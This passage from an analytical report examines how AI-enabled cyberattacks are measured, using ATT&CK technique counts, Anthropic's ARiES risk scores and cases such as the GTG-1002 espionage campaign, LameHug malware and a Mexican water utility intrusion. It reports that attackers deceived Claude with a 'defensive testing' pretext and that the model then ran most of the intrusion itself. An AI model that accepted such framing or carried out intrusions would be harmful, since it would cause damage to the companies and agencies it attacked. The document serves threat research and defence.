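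Defenders would have a larger effect on longer attacks. Suppose each of the 32 steps had an independent 5% chance of triggering an alarm that ended the run. Only 19% of otherwise successful runs would get through, so a model that finishes six runs in ten without defenders would finish about one in nine with them. These numbers are invented, and noisy agents would lose far more runs than careful ones. An agent that finds the right route after 50 failed attempts can get a perfect step score on an undefended range but be the easiest one to catch.

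AISI was planning ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks when it published these results. Sperisen and colleagues also recommend active defenders, but warn that such tests cost more and depend on the defenders' skill. An agent might score lower because it faced a better analyst, so evaluators would need to use the same defence for every agent and describe it alongside the score.

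## Techniques seen in real attacks that used AI

Outside a cyber range, attackers face networks that nobody prepared for them, and sometimes defenders who respond. Outsiders rarely see these attacks, but the companies that run AI models can see what attackers ask the models to do. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, labelled a year of malicious use of Anthropic's Claude models with ATT&CK techniques. They found that the number of techniques an attacker used was a poor guide to how dangerous the attacker was, and concluded that the most dangerous attackers differ from the rest in how they link techniques together.

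### How Anthropic labelled 832 accounts

Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards or Anthropic's threat intelligence staff had found the accounts. The study left out other accounts banned in that period that lacked enough detail to label. The researchers summarised each account's activity, extracted the attacker behaviour from the summary and matched it to version 18 of ATT&CK. This gave 13,873 observations of 482 different techniques and sub-techniques, under all 14 tactics of that version. About 1% of the observations came from the mobile matrix.

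The average is 16.7 observations per account, and the median account used 16 distinct techniques. These numbers are so close that each technique is probably counted only once per account. If so, someone who asked a single question about stealing passwords would add as much to the data as someone who worked on it for months.

MITRE's April 2026 release of ATT&CK has 821 techniques and sub-techniques across the Enterprise and Mobile matrices. Together, the 832 accounts covered about 59% of them, while the median account covered 2%.

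Version 19 of ATT&CK came out five weeks before Anthropic published the study. It split Defense Evasion, the most common tactic in the data, into two tactics. Of the accounts studied, 84.4% had used Defense Evasion, and about 55% had used the technique Impair Defenses, which appears under neither of the new tactics in the current matrix, as reproduced in Rees's *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*. Anyone who repeats the study next year will have to relabel the old data before comparing the two datasets.

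Verizon's 2026 *Data Breach Investigations Report* includes some of the results. Anthropic supplied eleven months of the same data for it, so the two publications are not independent evidence for these figures.

### How the risk score works

Guru and colleagues gave each account a score from 0 to 100, the AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES), which has three parts.

| Part | Points | What it rates |
|---|---|---|
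| Threat | 0–35 | The actor's intent, technical skill and attempts to avoid detection, and any signals from threat intelligence |
| Vulnerability | 0–35 | How far the model could help with the requested harm, and how risky the interface is |
| Impact | 0–30 | Actual or potential consequences |

Most of these ratings are judgements. Claude grades an actor's technical skill from their prompts and tool use, and Anthropic's safety classifiers and investigators rate the impact.

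Guru and colleagues add the three parts. Traditional risk formulas instead multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, which means a zero for any factor makes the whole risk zero. Guru and colleagues wanted to catch cases such as an attacker who has built working malware but has no known victim. Their formula could still give that attacker a score of up to 70.

The formula suits a company that has to decide which accounts to investigate first, but it limits what the study can show about coverage. The scores measure how concerning a case is, and Guru and colleagues state that the scores do not predict whether an attack will succeed. Anthropic's comparison of technique counts with ARiES therefore tests whether breadth predicts Anthropic's level of concern. Murray and colleagues did want to estimate success, so they multiplied the stages of an attack.

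### Breadth and risk

The number of techniques an account used correlated with its risk score at *r* = 0.27, so it accounted for about 7% of the variation in risk scores. Skill made little difference to how many techniques an actor used. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the least skilled actors used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20.

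Anthropic explains that the model now supplies skills that attackers once had to learn. Guru and colleagues suggest that five years ago, using 16 techniques might have indicated a mature, well-resourced operation. If anyone can request the sixteenth technique as easily as the first, the number of techniques no longer distinguishes experts from beginners.

Data from the two halves of the year also suggest that the technique count can miss a rise in risk. The median number of techniques was 16 in both halves, but the share of accounts with a medium risk score or higher rose from 33.5% to 56.1%. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of this rise. Attackers also used the model somewhat more for work inside a victim's network, which a technique count can't show. Account Discovery, in which an intruder looks for the accounts on a system, became 8.9% more common and Automated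 Exfiltration 6.2% more common, while Develop Capabilities fell by 12% and Phishing by 8.6%.

The correlation may be weak partly because of how Guru and colleagues chose the accounts. They needed enough detail to assign labels, so they probably left out many accounts with only one or two visible techniques. That would reduce the spread in breadth, which usually weakens a correlation. Among all the accounts that Anthropic banned, breadth might predict risk better than the 0.27 correlation suggests. The study also doesn't cover attackers whom Anthropic didn't catch or those who used other companies' models.

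A more basic problem is that the data record only what people used Claude for, which may be a small part of what they did. An experienced intruder might ask for help with five techniques and carry out thirty others by hand, and the data would show only the five. Evaluators who test an agent on their own network don't have this problem, because their logs record everything the agent does. The 0.27 figure therefore can't be applied directly to agents.

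The labels also don't show what worked. The most common sub-technique was Malware Development, which 560 accounts (67%) used Claude for. An account gets this label whether it attacked a victim with the malware or produced a program that never ran.

### Which techniques, rather than how many

Lateral Movement, the tactic of moving from one machine to another, was the best single marker of a risky account. The 54 accounts (of 832) that used Claude for it had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. Several techniques were three to five times as common among the highest-risk actors as in the whole group, including OS Credential Dumping, Remote Services (logging in to another machine over the network) and Web Shell (a hidden control page on a hacked server). Obfuscation and phishing were about equally common among high-risk and low-risk actors.

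A plain count discards this information. Weighted coverage could recover some of it, although weights have the problems that the two invented agents showed.

Part of the gap may come from the way Anthropic built the score. Guru and colleagues say that lateral movement, credential dumping and web shells carry the highest risk weight per actor in their scoring. If these activities add to the score directly, accounts that used them would score higher whatever else they did. Even without an explicit weight, an investigator who rates potential consequences will probably give more points to someone who is already inside a company's network. That judgement is sensible, but it means the finding partly reflects what the raters already believed.

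Lateral movement is also too rare to explain much about the whole group. The 6.5% of accounts that used it scored 10.5 points higher on average than the rest. If the scores had a standard deviation of about 9.6 points, that gap would correspond to a correlation of 0.27, the same as for the technique count. If the scores were more spread out, the correlation would be lower. Lateral movement may therefore identify a small group of dangerous accounts very well and still predict the scores of all 832 accounts no better than the technique count does.

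Anthropic expects even this marker to become less useful as more attackers use AI inside the networks they break into. Weights fitted to attackers in 2025 could be out of date within a year or two.

Attacks on Active Directory and its login tickets, on cloud infrastructure and on containers appeared less often in the observations than their importance in real intrusions would suggest. The data don't show why. Models could probably have helped with them, since dos Santos's agents carried out the Active Directory attacks on a practice lab. Attackers may already have good tools for these jobs, or few of them may have got far enough into a network to need help.

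### The GTG-1002 campaign

Anthropic's main evidence that linking techniques matters is a spying campaign it detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. Anthropic described the campaign that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. The group tried to break into about 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The Hacker News (2025) reports that some of the intrusions succeeded.

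The operators connected Claude Code to ordinary open-source penetration testing tools and split the attack into separate tasks. According to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, they also told Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a security company, and Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the operation independently.

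Guru and colleagues report that Claude scanned the targets, exploited a flaw in a public web server, collected credentials inside the victim's cloud systems and used them to reach other systems. It adjusted its approach when it found infrastructure that nobody had told it about. Human operators set the strategy and directed the final transfer of the stolen data to their own machine.

This group received the maximum score of 100. It used 30 techniques across 13 tactics. Dozens of medium-risk actors had similar profiles, and several low-risk actors used more than 30 techniques. In version 19 of the Enterprise matrix, 30 of 697 entries would be about 4% coverage.

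Guru and colleagues infer that the group was so much more dangerous than others with similar profiles because its scaffold let Claude link the stages of an attack on its own. The case does show that the number of techniques alone can't explain the score. An analyst who flagged every account with at least 30 techniques would have caught GTG-1002, but also several low-risk accounts and many medium-risk ones.

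The case is much weaker evidence that orchestration was the cause. A score of 100 requires full marks in every part of ARiES, including intent and consequences. A state-backed group with government victims would score well on both even if its staff had typed every command themselves. ARiES doesn't score orchestration separately, and the study doesn't rate it for each account, so it can't be compared with breadth. Orchestration is the investigators' explanation of one campaign, and they already knew the campaign's results when they scored it.

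The explanation also fits poorly with the study's finding that accounts using only the chat interface had about the same risk profiles as accounts using only agentic coding tools, even though ARiES gives more points for riskier interfaces. If the model's ability to act by itself mattered a great deal, the chat users should have scored lower. Guru and colleagues reply, in effect, that Claude Code has become ordinary (80% of the actors used it) and that the difference now lies in what attackers build around it. That may be right, but the evidence for it again comes mostly from GTG-1002.

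Anthropic could test the claim with its own records. Investigators could rate each account by how many steps the model linked without a human decision, and check whether that rating or the number of techniques better predicts a confirmed break-in. They could also compare the 30 targets of GTG-1002, since the group presumably used much the same scaffold and techniques against all of them but succeeded against only some. Studying the failures could show how much depended on the agent and how much on the victim's defences.

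Breadth was also relevant to this campaign. It used thirty techniques, almost twice the median, and an operation that runs from reconnaissance to stolen data needs at least one working technique at most stages. Tests on prepared networks, such as Irregular's, support the claim about linking better than the campaign does because they measure success directly.

### Two technique lists for one campaign

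MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue also records the campaign, under the title *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*. Its version 19 mapping cites Anthropic's November 2025 report as the source, so the two organisations were labelling the same events, but their lists of techniques differ.

| | Anthropic | MITRE |
|---|---|---|
| Techniques and sub-techniques | 30 | 26 |
| Tactics | 13 | 8, or 10 if Valid Accounts counts under every tactic it belongs to |
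| Remote Services: SSH | Yes | No |
| Exploitation of Remote Services | Yes | No |
| Archive Collected Data | Yes | No |

The first two techniques missing from MITRE's list belong to Lateral Movement. The list has no techniques from that tactic, although MITRE's written description of the campaign mentions lateral movement. MITRE recorded the use of stolen credentials on internal systems as Valid Accounts, which ATT&CK does not list under Lateral Movement. Both labels are defensible, but lateral movement was the best marker of risk in Anthropic's data, and a program that looked for it in MITRE's list would miss it in the highest-scoring case.

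Ten of MITRE's 26 entries belong to the two tactics for preparing an attack, Reconnaissance and Resource Development. One of the ten is for the group obtaining access to Claude Code, and another is for Claude documenting the attack as it went along. Both are useful to investigators, but they would inflate a coverage score.

Anthropic may have used internal records that MITRE couldn't see, which would explain some of the difference. But the totals, 30 and 26, are so close that comparing them alone would miss the disagreement about what the group did. The security vendors disagreed in much the same way when they labeled the same threats.

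### Whether orchestration needs an ATT&CK ID

Guru and colleagues fitted all 13,873 observations into existing ATT&CK categories, but they argue that ATT&CK misses what made GTG-1002 dangerous. It has no ID for an AI system that runs a whole attack, decides in real time where to go next or executes steps without a human. They propose new categories that cut across the existing ones, so investigators can record how techniques were linked. In June 2026 Anthropic said it was discussing this with MITRE.

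MITRE's releases give only an indirect answer. Version 19 came out in April, before the study, and Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026) summarised MITRE's approach as a focus on behaviour rather than tools. On this view, AI makes attacks faster and cheaper but doesn't change the underlying actions. The summary is second-hand, from a Russian security company, but it fits the way MITRE built the catalogue, in which guessing passwords counts as Brute Force whether the intruder types them or a program does.

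MITRE's Enterprise matrix grew by five techniques in version 20, and Rees marks three of them as new: Direct Prompt Injection, Indirect Prompt Injection and Anti-Automation Evasion. Prompt injection means planting instructions that an AI system then follows, so it concerns attacks on AI systems. None of the three names describes an AI system that directs an attack. It is unclear whether either of the other two techniques comes closer to what Anthropic asked for.

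Orchestration doesn't obviously belong in ATLAS, MITRE's other catalogue. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes ATLAS as a knowledge base of attacks that target AI systems. In the GTG-1002 attacks, the AI system was the attacker's tool, and the victims were ordinary companies and agencies.

There is a reasonable case for a new category, because defenders might well treat an agent differently from a person, and that is one of the curators' tests for a separate entry. An agent can probe dozens of services at once, at any hour, and its traces may lack the pauses a person takes to think. A common label would also let companies compare such cases.

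One argument against adding an orchestration technique to ATT&CK is that human teams orchestrate attacks too, and ATT&CK has never had a technique for planning well. Attack Flow is a more natural place to describe how steps depend on each other, and it could also record who made each decision.

The new category would barely change scores. If MITRE had given orchestration an ID, GTG-1002's technique count would have risen from 30 to 31, and several low-risk actors would still have had higher counts. An agent that linked two steps once could also get the same credit as one that ran a campaign against 30 organisations.

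### LameHug and a Mexican water utility

An earlier piece of malware, LameHug, uses AI without letting it direct the attack. Ukraine's national computer emergency team reported LameHug in July 2025 and linked it to the Russian military hacking group APT28. The malware sends fixed instructions to a language model hosted online and runs the commands that the model returns. These commands collect information about the infected computer and documents from it.

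LameHug's activity falls mostly under two ATT&CK techniques, System Information Discovery and Data from Local System, which ordinary malware has used for many years. MITRE interpreted LameHug as a pilot for future AI attacks, according to Infosecurity's interview with Marissa Dotter. A technique count would not show this, because the labels would be the same if the malware's developers had written the commands in advance. The count would still reflect LameHug's capability accurately, because the developers had already chosen the steps and the model only filled in the commands. In the GTG-1002 campaign, by contrast, Claude chose many of its own next steps.

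The industrial security company Dragos investigated another case and reports in *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* that an unidentified attacker used commercial AI between December 2025 and February 2026 to compromise 11 Mexican government organisations and a city's water utility. At the utility, the AI identified a neighbouring operational technology network, although the attacker had not prompted it about industrial systems. This attack is probably the Mexican campaign that MITRE added in version 20.

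WaterISAC's notice *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* says the attacker had shown no expertise in industrial systems but found and pursued a route towards them within hours of entering the office network. WaterISAC, the water industry's information-sharing body, also judges that such attacks are not yet autonomous or highly sophisticated.

An analyst would classify the AI's find under Discovery, the same tactic that covers checking an internet connection. That label would not show that the model noticed the network on its own, or that the attacker might never have looked for it. To record this, an investigator would have to note beside each technique whether a person or the model chose it, much as defence testers note which steps their controllers granted.
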